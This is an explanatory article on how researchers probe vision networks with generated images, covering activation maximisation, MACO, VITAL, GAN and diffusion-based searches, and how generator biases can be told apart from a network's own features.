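# Probing vision networks with generated images, and telling the network's features from the generator's biases

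## Why generate images to study a vision network

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input. Some sort photographs into categories, and others turn a photograph into a form that a language model can use to answer questions about it. A vision network learns through training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough, but the finished weights have no labels explaining what each part of the network detects. To find out what one part detects, researchers present many images and record which ones make it respond, roughly as neuroscientists did with single cells in a cat's visual cortex.

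Since 2009 researchers have also created images to study vision networks, optimizing each one to produce as strong a response as possible. Since 2016 they have often used a trained image generator to do this. Generators made the results much easier to interpret, but the images also reflect the generator's own regularities.

### From pixels to activations

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and a series of layers transforms this grid. Two designs are common. In the older one, the convolutional network, each number in a layer is a weighted sum over a small patch of the previous layer, with negative results set to zero. The same weights apply at every position, producing a map of values that are high wherever the patch matches the pattern in the weights. The newer design, the transformer, cuts the image into patches and represents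 each patch as a long list of numbers. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied the vision part of Google's Gemma 3, which turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 such lists.

Deeper layers of a vision network detect more complex features. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. They found detectors for edges and curves in the first layers and for wheels or floppy ears in later ones. The network detected a dog's head by combining features such as eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

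A unit is any part of the network that produces a number for a given image, and that number is the unit's activation. The smallest unit is a neuron, which produces a single value at a single position. A channel is the same neuron taken across all positions, usually with the values averaged into one. In a classifier, each output class is also a unit. For example, a classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has a unit whose activation is the final score for "bell pepper".

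A unit can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the layer's activity is the list of numbers *v* and the weights are *w*, the direction's activation is the sum of the products, *w · v*. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A direction can represent something that no single neuron does. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and searched for an image that activated the sum. They got a black and white mosaic. Random directions also often seemed meaningful to them, though less often than single neurons did.

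### Why one neuron responds to several things

Some neurons in vision networks respond to several different things, and researchers call them polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it detects a subtle shape shared by cats and cars, because images optimised for the neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common form.

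The leading explanation is superposition. A network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "contains fur") than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. This works as long as the features are rare. For example, a single number can carry two features if one is stored as a positive value and the other as a negative value. When the two seldom occur in the same image, the sign shows which one is present, and later neurons can recover each by discarding values of the wrong sign. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers this two-feature case. As the features get rarer, this kind of readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training once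 the features are rare enough.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Even if two features have directions at right angles to each other, two neurons will both respond to both features when those directions are diagonal to the neurons' axes.

Either way, it makes sense to look for better directions than the single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that does this. It re-expresses a layer's activity as

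*v* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ

where *b* is a fixed offset, the directions *w* come from a large learned set, and nearly all the coefficients *a* are zero for any one image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active components. Each component is a sparse autoencoder feature, and its coefficient is its activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied the method to CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with text. One of CLIP's own neurons fired for objects from cellphones to rulers, and one autoencoder feature fired for parrots. The paper also scored how alike the images are that activate a unit. The best original neurons reached 0.01, and the best features of one autoencoder no wider than the layer itself reached between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer.

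These features are only estimates of what the network represents. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They also report that an autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several. Like a neuron, a sparse autoencoder feature has no label, so somebody has to find out what activates it.

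### Looking through a dataset

The simplest way is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the top of the list. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the top nine as common practice. This is a better method than it may sound. When Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict which images would activate a channel, participants who had studied synthetic images were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and participants who had studied strongly activating photographs did better still. (The synthetic images came from the 2017 method, which uses no trained generator.)

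But a collection of photographs may not include the image that would reveal what a network has learned. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 hidden associations in an image classifier. For one of them, they pasted a smiley emoji into one in every 3,000 training images and relabelled those images "bullfrog". The trained network then classified 95.8% of test images as bullfrogs when the emoji was added, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points with all 12 associations in place. Someone who ranked ordinary photographs by their bullfrog score would presumably find bullfrogs at the top and suspect nothing. The emoji is an artificial case, but ranking photographs would also miss the network's response to any unusual object or combination of objects that the collection lacks.

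Adding photographs brings diminishing gains. Ferrando and colleagues had a language model explain autoencoder features from their top images, and the gains from a larger collection tapered off beyond about 15,000 images. Choosing images by a threshold also has a statistical problem. Images that activate a unit very strongly are rare, so the chosen set tends to consist mostly of images that barely pass the threshold. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed in a two-dimensional toy model that such sets also change more under a small shift of the threshold than a smoothly weighted selection does.

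The other limit is that a photograph doesn't show which of its parts mattered, and this would be true even if we had every photograph in the world. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch could be responding to the bird or to the branch, and the two often appear together.

Ferrando and colleagues found nearly this case. Besides explaining features from their top images, they fed the network a blank white image, added a feature's direction to its internal activity, and had the attached language model describe the result. For one feature, the top images led to a description of a bird perched among blossoms, and the blank image led to a description of dense, thin branches with berries. They then took the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. In InternVL3, another of the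 models they studied, the language model described a background feature as an animal in 125 of the 300 cases when it was given the top images, even though a heatmap overlaid on each photograph marked the active region. When the researchers blacked out every inactive region instead, the count fell to 19, so a good mask removes much of the ambiguity. Because the 300 features were picked for disagreement, these counts are weak evidence of how common the error is overall.

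### Three kinds of generator

Generating images can in principle avoid both limits, because the images don't have to exist already and the researcher can vary one part and leave the others out. Most of this work uses three kinds of generator.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent code, which is a list of numbers, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated images, while the generator is trained to make it fail more often. After training, the generated images resemble the training photographs, and similar codes give similar images, which makes the codes convenient to search. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator, trained partly in this way, that uses a code of 4,096 numbers to make images with roughly 155,000 pixel values.

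To train a diffusion model, engineers add varying amounts of random noise to photographs, and the model learns to estimate the noise in each one. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. The early steps settle the broad layout, and the later ones fill in the fine detail. Because the model learned its estimates from photographs, each step moves the picture towards what photographs usually look like. The gradual process also lets a researcher adjust the picture along the way, for instance to increase the activation of a unit in the vision network.

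A text-to-image model is usually a diffusion model with one more input. It trains on captioned images, and the network that estimates the noise receives the caption, converted into numbers, along with the noisy image. After training, a written prompt guides every step of generation. A researcher can get a picture of nearly anything without a camera or a dataset, but the prompt determines very little of what the picture contains. Someone who types "a parrot" gets a species, a perch, a background and a light source they didn't specify.

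### Finding and testing

One reason researchers generate images is to find out what activates a unit when nobody has a good guess yet. They search for images that activate the unit, then form a hypothesis from what those images show. Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced images of branches and trees, but no birds.

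Generated images can also test a guess that someone has already stated. The researcher chooses what the images contain and measures the activation. In the captioning case, the guess was by then obvious, and the test was to edit the bird out of a real photograph. The network still reported a bird. A text-to-image model lets researchers run many such tests. Ferrando and colleagues gave each written explanation of a feature to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and estimated how often the resulting pictures activated the feature more than randomly chosen photographs did.

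A search for what a unit responds to can miss it because the generator cannot draw it. A test of a hypothesis about the unit can also pass because of something else in the picture. For example, a generator asked for a bird perched among blossoms draws the blossoms too, so a feature for branches could pass a test of the hypothesis "bird". The experiment's scores are compatible with this. For InternVL3, explanations written from heatmaps did as well on the generated pictures as explanations written from masked photographs (0.775 against 0.768, where 0.5 is chance), even though the heatmap explanations had often named an animal instead of the background.

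### From free search to real photographs

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged search methods along a range, according to how much freedom the search has to create the image. At one end, the search may change any pixel in any way that raises the unit's activation. This produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns. The unit responds strongly to it, but a person recognises almost nothing in it. At the other end, the search may only pick from existing photographs, which makes it the same as dataset search, with the limits already described.

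The methods in between use constraints of increasing strength. Some penalise fine-grained noise, for instance by blurring the image slightly at each step. Others require the image to keep activating the unit after small shifts and rotations. The strongest constraint is a learned image prior, such as a generator, which limits the search to pictures resembling its training data. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations, but the resulting images have little connection to how the network behaves in practice. Strengthening the constraints makes the images more realistic but reintroduces those correlations. Learned priors gave the most photorealistic pictures, but according to the article, "it may be unclear what came from the model being visualized", because the prior also supplies part of the picture.

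A formula from Zhou and colleagues makes the trade-off precise. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of image *x* among natural images and *s*(*x*) the unit's activation. Among all distributions of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level, the one closest to natural images (by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · exp(*β s*(*x*)) / *Z*

where *β* sets how strongly the activation counts and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. At *β* = 0 the unit drops out and only ordinary images remain. Raising *β* favours images that activate the unit. Now take some property that has nothing to do with the activation, in the sense that it is statistically independent of *s* under *p*. It appears under *q* exactly as often as it did under *p*, however large *β* gets. And a property that merely tends to accompany high activations, as branches accompany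 birds, can become more common although the unit doesn't respond to it. In practice a generator stands in for *p*, and its omissions and excesses come along.

Olah and colleagues could argue that everything in an image found without a generator was there because it made the neuron fire more. That argument no longer holds when the search uses a generator. For the "bell pepper" class, searches with simple constraints tend to give scattered pieces of pepper, which led Nguyen and colleagues to ask whether the network had learned the whole vegetable or only distinctive parts such as the shiny green skin. A generator trained on photographs can draw a whole pepper, perhaps with a stalk, a shadow and a table under it. The skin may be there because the unit responds to it, and the table because peppers in photographs often lie on tables, so the image alone doesn't show which parts depend on what the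 unit prefers.

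## Searching for an image that activates a unit

Activation maximisation starts from random noise and changes the image in many small steps, each of which raises the unit's activation a little. The researcher first chooses the number to maximise and whether the search will adjust the pixels, the waves that add up to an image, or a generator's latent code. The second choice mostly determines whether a person can interpret the result.

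### Choosing what to maximise

In a convolutional network, the search can target one neuron at one position or a whole channel. An image that maximises a channel has to activate its neurons at every position, so it can't show whether a single neuron responds only when the pattern is in one particular place. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) therefore targeted single neurons. A transformer has no channels in the same sense. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) took the same entry from the list of numbers that represents each patch, combined it across all patches, and treated it as a channel.

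For an output class there are two candidates. The last layer gives class *k* a score *z*ₖ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose there are only two classes, each with a score of 5 and therefore a probability of 0.5. If one class's score drops to 0, the other's probability rises to 0.993, although its score hasn't changed. A search that maximises a class's probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for other classes, and most researchers maximise the score instead. Maximising scores also gave better-looking images in *Feature Visualization*, though this may simply be because softmax makes the search harder.

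The probability can still be the more useful target when two classes look alike. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) maximised scores and got almost indistinguishable pictures for "Indian elephant" and "African elephant". When they maximised probabilities instead in a preliminary trial, the two pictures differed, but in patterns that nobody could yet fully interpret.

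### Climbing the gradient

At each step, the computer works out how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter in red, green or blue. These numbers form the gradient, and the search moves the image a short way along it:

*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂*s*(*x*)/∂*x*

Here *s*(*x*) is the activation and *η* sets the step size. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps for each image.

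The search can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change lowers the activation even though a very different image would raise it. Researchers therefore repeat the search from several noise images. Even if all the runs produce the same picture, the unit may respond to other things.

### Why free pixels produce noise

The fine patterns that fill an image after a free pixel search are high frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves, from long ones that carry the general shading to very short, high-frequency ones that carry the finest detail, and photographs contain mostly long ones.

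Part of the cause is the network's architecture. Many layers move their window several pixels at a time, or summarise blocks of values, so some pixels feed into more calculations than their neighbours. The gradient is larger at those pixels, so each step adds a checkerboard pattern to the image. According to *Feature Visualization*, this is only part of the explanation. Zhu and Cangelosi also point to networks' sensitivity to small high-frequency changes, which lets an attacker change a photograph's classification without visibly altering it.

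Blurring the image at each step removes the fine patterns, but it also weakens real edges. A filter that smooths flat areas and preserves edges does a little better.

Jitter means shifting the image by a small random number of pixels before computing each gradient. A fine pattern that activates the unit only when exactly aligned with the network's grid stops activating it after a one-pixel shift, while a wheel or an eye still does, so over many steps the search keeps the patterns that tolerate shifts. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

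With a Fourier representation, the search adjusts the waves that make up the image instead of the pixel values, and the waves are scaled so that broad ones are easier to change than fine ones. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels have values *a* = 10*c* + *d* and *b* = 10*c* − *d*, and the search adjusts *c* and *d*. The factor of 10 makes the gradient for *c* ten times larger, and each change in *c* then moves both pixels ten times as far. In plain gradient ascent, the pixels' shared brightness therefore changes 100 times as fast, relative to the difference between them, as it would if the search adjusted the pixels directly. The best possible image is the same, but the search takes a different route to it and may stop at a different local peak. If the gradient keeps pointing toward a fine pattern, the pattern will still form eventually.

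### Fixing the mix of frequencies: MACO

These remedies worked well on the networks of 2017 and less well on later ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method to make ten pictures for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the pictures had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Pictures made from an older network such as VGG didn't have this excess.

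Their method, MACO, removes the search's control over this. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. MACO sets all the magnitudes *r* to their average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases *φ*:

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r* · exp(*iφ*))

where *F*⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image. Phase matters more than magnitude for recognising objects, because an edge appears where the crests of many waves line up. The method needs only two random changes at each step. It crops the image to about a quarter of its size, and it adds a little noise. MACO also averages the gradients over the whole search to see which regions they affected most, and it makes the rest of the picture transparent.

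When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency, the cropping and the noise one after another, the class score on one transformer rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the pictures became less similar to photographs by a standard measure. So the pictures people find readable are far from the images that activate the unit most. In their main comparison, six other classifiers recognised the MACO pictures more often than the Fourier ones for all three networks. For pictures made from a ResNet, their classifications were correct 82% to 97% of the time.

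### Matching real images: VITAL

MACO fixes one statistic of the whole image. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) constrain many statistics inside the network and do not maximise the activation. They choose 50 reference images for the unit and search for a picture whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the references. For an output class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit in a middle layer, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

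The method compares distributions by sorting the values of each channel. For example, a channel with four positions might have sorted values of 0, 0, 1 and 8, averaged over the references, because the pattern usually appears once. If the search fills the picture with copies of the pattern, the channel's values become 8, 8, 8 and 8. The squared differences from the reference values, 64, 64, 49 and 0, then push the search to remove most of the copies. Sorting discards the positions, so comparing a single channel gives no information about where the pattern belongs. This may be one reason the method has trouble with complicated layouts such as that of an ambulance.

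The results on a ResNet-50 look very strong. The table includes DeepInversion, an older method for visualizing classes that also uses feature statistics. The evaluation used CLIP, the separate network trained on images paired with text, to test whether each image could be matched to the right class name out of 1,000.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 names the class | CLIP names the class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
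| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | (only correctly classified ones used) | 69.1% |

The low figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with the 82% to 97% that Fel and colleagues reported from other classifiers. The two papers used different versions of the ResNet and different image sizes. Size matters a lot. When Görgün and colleagues enlarged the MACO pictures from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side, ResNet-50's accuracy on them fell to 2.1%. A ranking of methods can therefore depend on settings that have little to do with the idea behind each method.

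In the user study, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name or a set of strongly activating image crops, and then described other pictures in their own words. VITAL got roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as the other methods. The descriptions of its pictures were also closer to the true class name, with a median text similarity more than 0.2 higher. In a separate study, 42 people used the pictures to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit. For nine units in middle layers, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier pictures. Görgün and colleagues give no score for people who saw no pictures. In Fel and colleagues' pilot of a similar task, people who saw no pictures were right in 83% of trials, so much of the 95% may come from common sense about the photographs.

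The larger worry is how the reference images influence the picture. For an output class, the basic version of VITAL never uses the class's score. The picture depends on the earlier layers and on photographs that somebody else labelled. The first section described a classifier that had learned to call anything with a smiley emoji a bullfrog. With ordinary bullfrog photographs as references, VITAL would presumably produce a bullfrog without the emoji. Neither high accuracy nor the user study would reveal the omission.

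An experiment by Görgün and colleagues supports this concern. When they added 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet-50 still assigned them to the class 99.9% of the time. Content from the added images had entered the pictures, but ResNet-50's classifications did not reveal it.

For units in middle layers, VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit. If grass appears in every reference photograph of a bird but contributes nothing to a beak detector, the weighting should remove the grass. VITAL can also apply the weighting to classes, but this makes the images harder to read. The image for "agaric" then shows only the mushroom's cap and the colour of its spores, though it is arguably a more accurate picture of what the classifier uses.

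### Searching a generator's latent code

A generator constrains the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues used generators that turn the internal activity of CaffeNet, an eight-layer image classifier, back into images. For their main results, they chose the generator for fc6, the first of CaffeNet's last three layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole image.

This generator learns to reconstruct a photograph from only the 4,096 activations that the photograph produces in CaffeNet's fc6 layer. Its output should resemble the original pixel by pixel and produce similar features when passed back through CaffeNet. The generator also learns to produce images that a discriminator, trained at the same time, cannot distinguish from real photographs.

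After training, the generator *G* stays fixed, and so does the network under study. The search adjusts only the code *y*, looking for

*ŷ* = argmax over *y* of [ *s*(*G*(*y*)) − *λ*‖*y*‖ ], with *λ* = 0.005

The gradient runs from the unit back to the image, and from the image back through the generator to the code. The term *λ*‖*y*‖ is a small penalty on codes with large values. Nguyen and colleagues also computed the standard deviation of each of the code's 4,096 numbers on real photographs, and clipped each number to between 0 and 3 of its standard deviations. Zero is the lower limit because fc6 sets negative values to zero. Clipping improved the pictures substantially, probably because it kept the code near values the generator had learned to draw. It limits each number separately, though, so the search can still reach combinations that no photograph produces.

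Nguyen and colleagues also tried generators for other layers. Searching with codes from convolutional layers typically produced fragments repeated across the picture, while searching with fc6 codes produced coherent objects. This happened even though convolutional codes preserve more detail and allow much better reconstructions of photographs. In a reconstruction, the code comes from a real photograph, so its parts are already consistent with each other. In activation maximisation, the search has to construct the code. Each number in a convolutional code describes one small area, so none of them specifies whether the image contains one robin or four. The numbers in an fc6 code describe the whole image, including how many objects there are and how large they are. Another possible reason, according to Nguyen and colleagues, is that convolutional codes contain far more numbers and are harder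 to search.

The method transfers unevenly. It worked well on a network of nearly the same design that had learned to classify 205 kinds of places. The pictures got worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for ResNet-50, as the design moved further from CaffeNet's, although the greater depth of these networks may also weaken the gradient. Human and animal faces came out badly even for CaffeNet. There is also a selection effect. Nguyen and colleagues chose *λ*, the step size and the number of steps by looking for the best pictures, and they found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit. (They checked separately, by training networks on altered photographs, how far the generator shaped the results.)

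### Evolving the code without a gradient

Computing a gradient requires access to every weight between the image and the unit, which no one has for a living brain. But a code of a few thousand numbers is small enough to search by trial and error. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to find images that activate neurons in the visual cortex of awake macaques. A genetic algorithm produced codes, the generator turned them into images, and the neurons' firing rates as the monkey viewed the images determined which codes shaped the next generation. The evolved images activated the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did.

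Later work often uses the algorithm CMA-ES. It draws a batch of codes from a normal distribution, scores each one, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the codes that scored best. Units in artificial networks are useful for tuning such algorithms because researchers can run far more trials on them than on an animal. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) systematically evaluated the method on these units.

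Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for the same neurons. One used the generator for fc6, which tends to draw textures without whole objects, and the other used BigGAN, which nearly always draws an object. For one site in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the texture search ended in a brown curved surface and the object search in a bird-like creature on grass. Both images activated the site about equally. Wang and Ponce think the site responded to a curved edge, which appears in both the brown surface and the creature's neck. Someone who had seen only the BigGAN result could easily have concluded that the site responded specifically to birds.

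Across all sites, pairs of images from the same site were only slightly more alike than pairs from different sites (0.414 against 0.397 on one similarity measure, with a spread of about 0.08). This gives some statistical support for shared local features, but individual pairs can still be misleading.

### What each choice assumes

A free pixel search assumes nothing about images, but every remedy for its noise adds an assumption that is wrong for some units. Blurring removes fine detail as noise, which is a mistake if the unit detects fine texture. Jitter favours patterns that activate the unit in several positions, so it is poorly suited to a unit tuned to an edge in one exact place. MACO assumes that the unit's preferred image has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, and Fel and colleagues concede that showing a misleading feature the network has learned may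 require a different mix.

Searching in a latent code assumes that the generator can draw what the unit responds to. Wang and Ponce report a clear case where this assumption fails. In V1, the first cortical area for vision, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, the search succeeded at all 10 sites with the texture generator and at none of them with BigGAN. In the inferotemporal cortex the two were nearly equal, with 67 and 65 successes out of 106. A search may therefore fail because of the generator rather than the unit. The fc6 generator can probably draw a wide range of images because of how it was trained. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream*, even codes that weren't used in its training can produce arbitrary mixtures of contours, spots and colours that don't resemble any object.

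### Showing more than one facet

All these searches look for a single best image, which can hide the fact that a unit responds to many things. Cadena and colleagues illustrate the problem with complex cells, neurons in V1 that respond to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever the stripes fall. In a realistic model of such a cell, every position gives more than 80% of the maximum activation, but one position gives slightly more than the rest. Starting from six different noise images, the search found that same position four times. The resulting image looks just like the one for a simple cell, which responds to stripes in only one position.

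Their solution is to optimise a batch of images together and reward them for being different:

*L* = Σᵢ *s*(*x*ᵢ) + *α* Σᵢ log *P*(*x*ᵢ) + *λ* · min *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The middle term favours images to which a model of natural images assigns high probability. (This *λ* is unrelated to the one above.) The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured in the layer before the unit. The smallest distance is needed because the average can be misleading. If half the batch shows stripes in one position and the other half shows them in the opposite position, the average distance is large, yet the batch contains only two different images. Cadena and colleagues raised *λ* until the average activation was about to fall below 90% of the maximum.

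They applied this to 256 units in an early layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. The smallest distance grew by a factor of 2 to 100 while the activation stayed above 90%. It grew much less for units in a copy of the network with random weights, so the tolerance comes from training. One unit responded to a dark grid of a certain scale, in any position and at any angle. Another responded to a round shape in the lower half of its field, in many colours and sizes.

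*Feature Visualization* used a similar term to generate a diverse batch of images for one neuron. The image generated without the term had suggested, plausibly but wrongly, that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some images in the batch had no eyes, which suggested that it detected fur texture instead, and the photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of fur. But the article notes that the term can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

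Real images offer another way to separate facets. Görgün and colleagues clustered the patches that activate a unit and made one VITAL picture for each cluster. The pictures for one channel of ResNet-50 showed a burrito and a dog's body, and those for another showed a mattress and a racing car. This method separates unrelated things more cleanly than a diversity term does, but it can't show a facet that is missing from the photographs, whereas a diversity term can if the image prior lets the search produce it.

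## Steering a diffusion model towards a unit

A diffusion model's starting noise is as large as the image, so it is harder to search than a GAN's short latent code. Researchers instead guide the denoising towards images that activate the unit, search for a prompt whose images activate it, or train a diffusion model to generate images from the vision network's activations.

### Guiding each denoising step

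Guidance changes the image slightly at every denoising step to raise the unit's activation. But a half-finished image is mostly noise, and the vision network was trained on clean photographs, so its response to such an image means little. EnergyDPS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, instead estimates the finished image at each step and measures the activation on that estimate.

The estimate is possible because the amount of noise at each step is known. At step *i*, the noisy image is

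*x*ᵢ = √*a*ᵢ · (clean image) + √(1 − *a*ᵢ) · (noise)

where *a*ᵢ is close to 0 at the start of generation and close to 1 at the end. The diffusion model estimates the noise, and solving the equation gives an estimate of the clean image, *x̂*₀. For example, if *a*ᵢ is 0.36, a noisy pixel is 0.6 times the clean value plus 0.8 times the noise. If the pixel's value is 0.7 and the model puts the noise at 0.5, the clean value should be (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.5.

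EnergyDPS begins with pure noise and repeats three operations until the noise is gone:

1. The diffusion model estimates the noise in *x*ᵢ, which gives *x̂*₀.
2. An ordinary denoising step mixes *x*ᵢ with *x̂*₀ and adds a little fresh noise. Call the result *x*′.
3. The vision network computes the activation *s*(*x̂*₀), and its gradient nudges the image:

*x*ᵢ₋₁ = *x*′ + *ζ*ᵢ *β* · ∂*s*(*x̂*₀)/∂*x*ᵢ

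Here *ζ*ᵢ is the step size and *β* is the strength of the guidance. The gradient runs back through the vision network to the estimated image, and from there through the diffusion model to the noisy image. Later denoising steps tend to remove patterns that don't belong in photographs, whereas an unconstrained search over pixels would keep them.

The method is an approximation. Early in the process, the estimate is blurry, roughly an average of all the pictures the noise could still become. A unit's activation on that average can differ a lot from its average activation on the individual pictures. A unit that detects whiskers might give no useful signal until the image is nearly done. Zhou and colleagues prove that an exact correction would sample from the tilted distribution described in the first section, but nobody can compute that correction directly. Another network could learn to predict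 it, but each unit and each guidance strength would need a new one. This is impractical for thousands of sparse autoencoder features, so Zhou and colleagues accept the approximation.

EnergyDPS was tested on DINOv3, a vision network that learned from images without labels. The units were features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained on a middle layer with a million ImageNet photographs. Each feature produces a 16 by 16 map of activations. Its score was 0.3 times the highest value in the map plus 0.7 times the average of the positive values, because the highest value alone gave less stable results and more repetitive textures. Even with a diffusion model, the search needed some restraints set by hand, such as this weighting and a cap on the activation. Guidance was switched off at any step where the activation had passed the cap.

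Researchers also choose how strong to make the guidance. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues made 2,000 images at each of several strengths and measured how far each set was from the diffusion model's ordinary output. Two unguided sets differed by 0.32 on their measure. Guided sets with mean activations of 6.17, 10.28 and 16.17 differed from the unguided images by 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7, respectively. Strongly guided images are therefore far from the model's ordinary output, even though they may look natural.

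Weaker guidance can reveal things that the strongest images don't show. For another feature, images with low activation had green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. Images with high activation always had a ball, in more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only these would probably call the feature a tennis ball detector, but the court apparently activates it a little by itself, since some of the weaker images have no visible ball.

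### Searching for a prompt

A researcher can also leave the denoising alone and search for a prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, did this with invented words. A text-to-image model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, and these numbers don't have to correspond to a real word. The search adjusts them to find

*t*\* = argmax over *t* of the average of *s*(*G*(*z*, *t*)) over *z*

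where *t* is the prompt in numerical form, *z* is the starting noise and *G* is the generator. The average matters. If the search uses the same noise every time, the prompt fits that noise and stops working with any other, so DiffExplainer draws new noise at each step. The gradient also has to pass through the entire denoising process, which would be very slow with hundreds of steps. DiffExplainer uses a fast type of diffusion model that needs fewer than ten.

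The researcher can fix part of the prompt. Putting "A texture of" before the invented word steers the search towards textures that activate the unit.

When Pennisi and colleagues maximised the "bee" class of CaffeNet, they got flowers. For "dog sled" they got dogs, snow and trees, but no sled. The fc6 generator from the previous section produced bees for the "bee" class. Pennisi and colleagues argue that it masked the classifier's bias, because it can only produce what its training images contained.

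I think this is half right, one might say, but the missing bee is weaker evidence than the flowers.

The classifier confidently labelled the pictures of flowers "bee", so the flowers do show something about it. But the search maximised the probability of "bee", and once a picture of flowers brings that probability close to 1, adding a bee can barely raise it. The search can also stop at a local maximum. Pennisi and colleagues report that the result depends on the starting seed and that some runs end in unclear images.

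Pennisi and colleagues also tried to automate the search for such biases. For each of 90 ImageNet classes, they took the five features that mattered most to the classifier, generated images for each feature, and used a segmentation model to find the object. If the object took up too little of the images, they counted the feature as spurious, meaning that it responds to something that merely accompanies the object. For animal classes where human annotators had called all five features spurious, or none of them, the method agreed with the annotators more than 80% of the time. For classes with a mixture, agreement fell to about 50%, the level of random guessing. The researchers attribute this to the annotations, which may be right, but the mixed classes are also the ones where the method has to distinguish spurious features from the others.

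### Searching for real words: DEXTER

Nobody can read an invented word. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, therefore restricted the search to real ones.

In the text stage, DEXTER starts with a sentence containing up to six gaps, such as "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes the sentence. On its own, BERT would choose the words most common in those positions, so DEXTER puts a list of 768 adjustable numbers in front of the sentence. These numbers are the only things the search changes. For each gap, BERT scores all 30,522 entries in its vocabulary, and a randomised function called the Gumbel-softmax picks one while still passing back an approximate gradient. DEXTER then looks up the same word in the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. A word missing from that vocabulary becomes a row of zeros, which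 is useless as a prompt, so the search adjusts the numbers to avoid such words.

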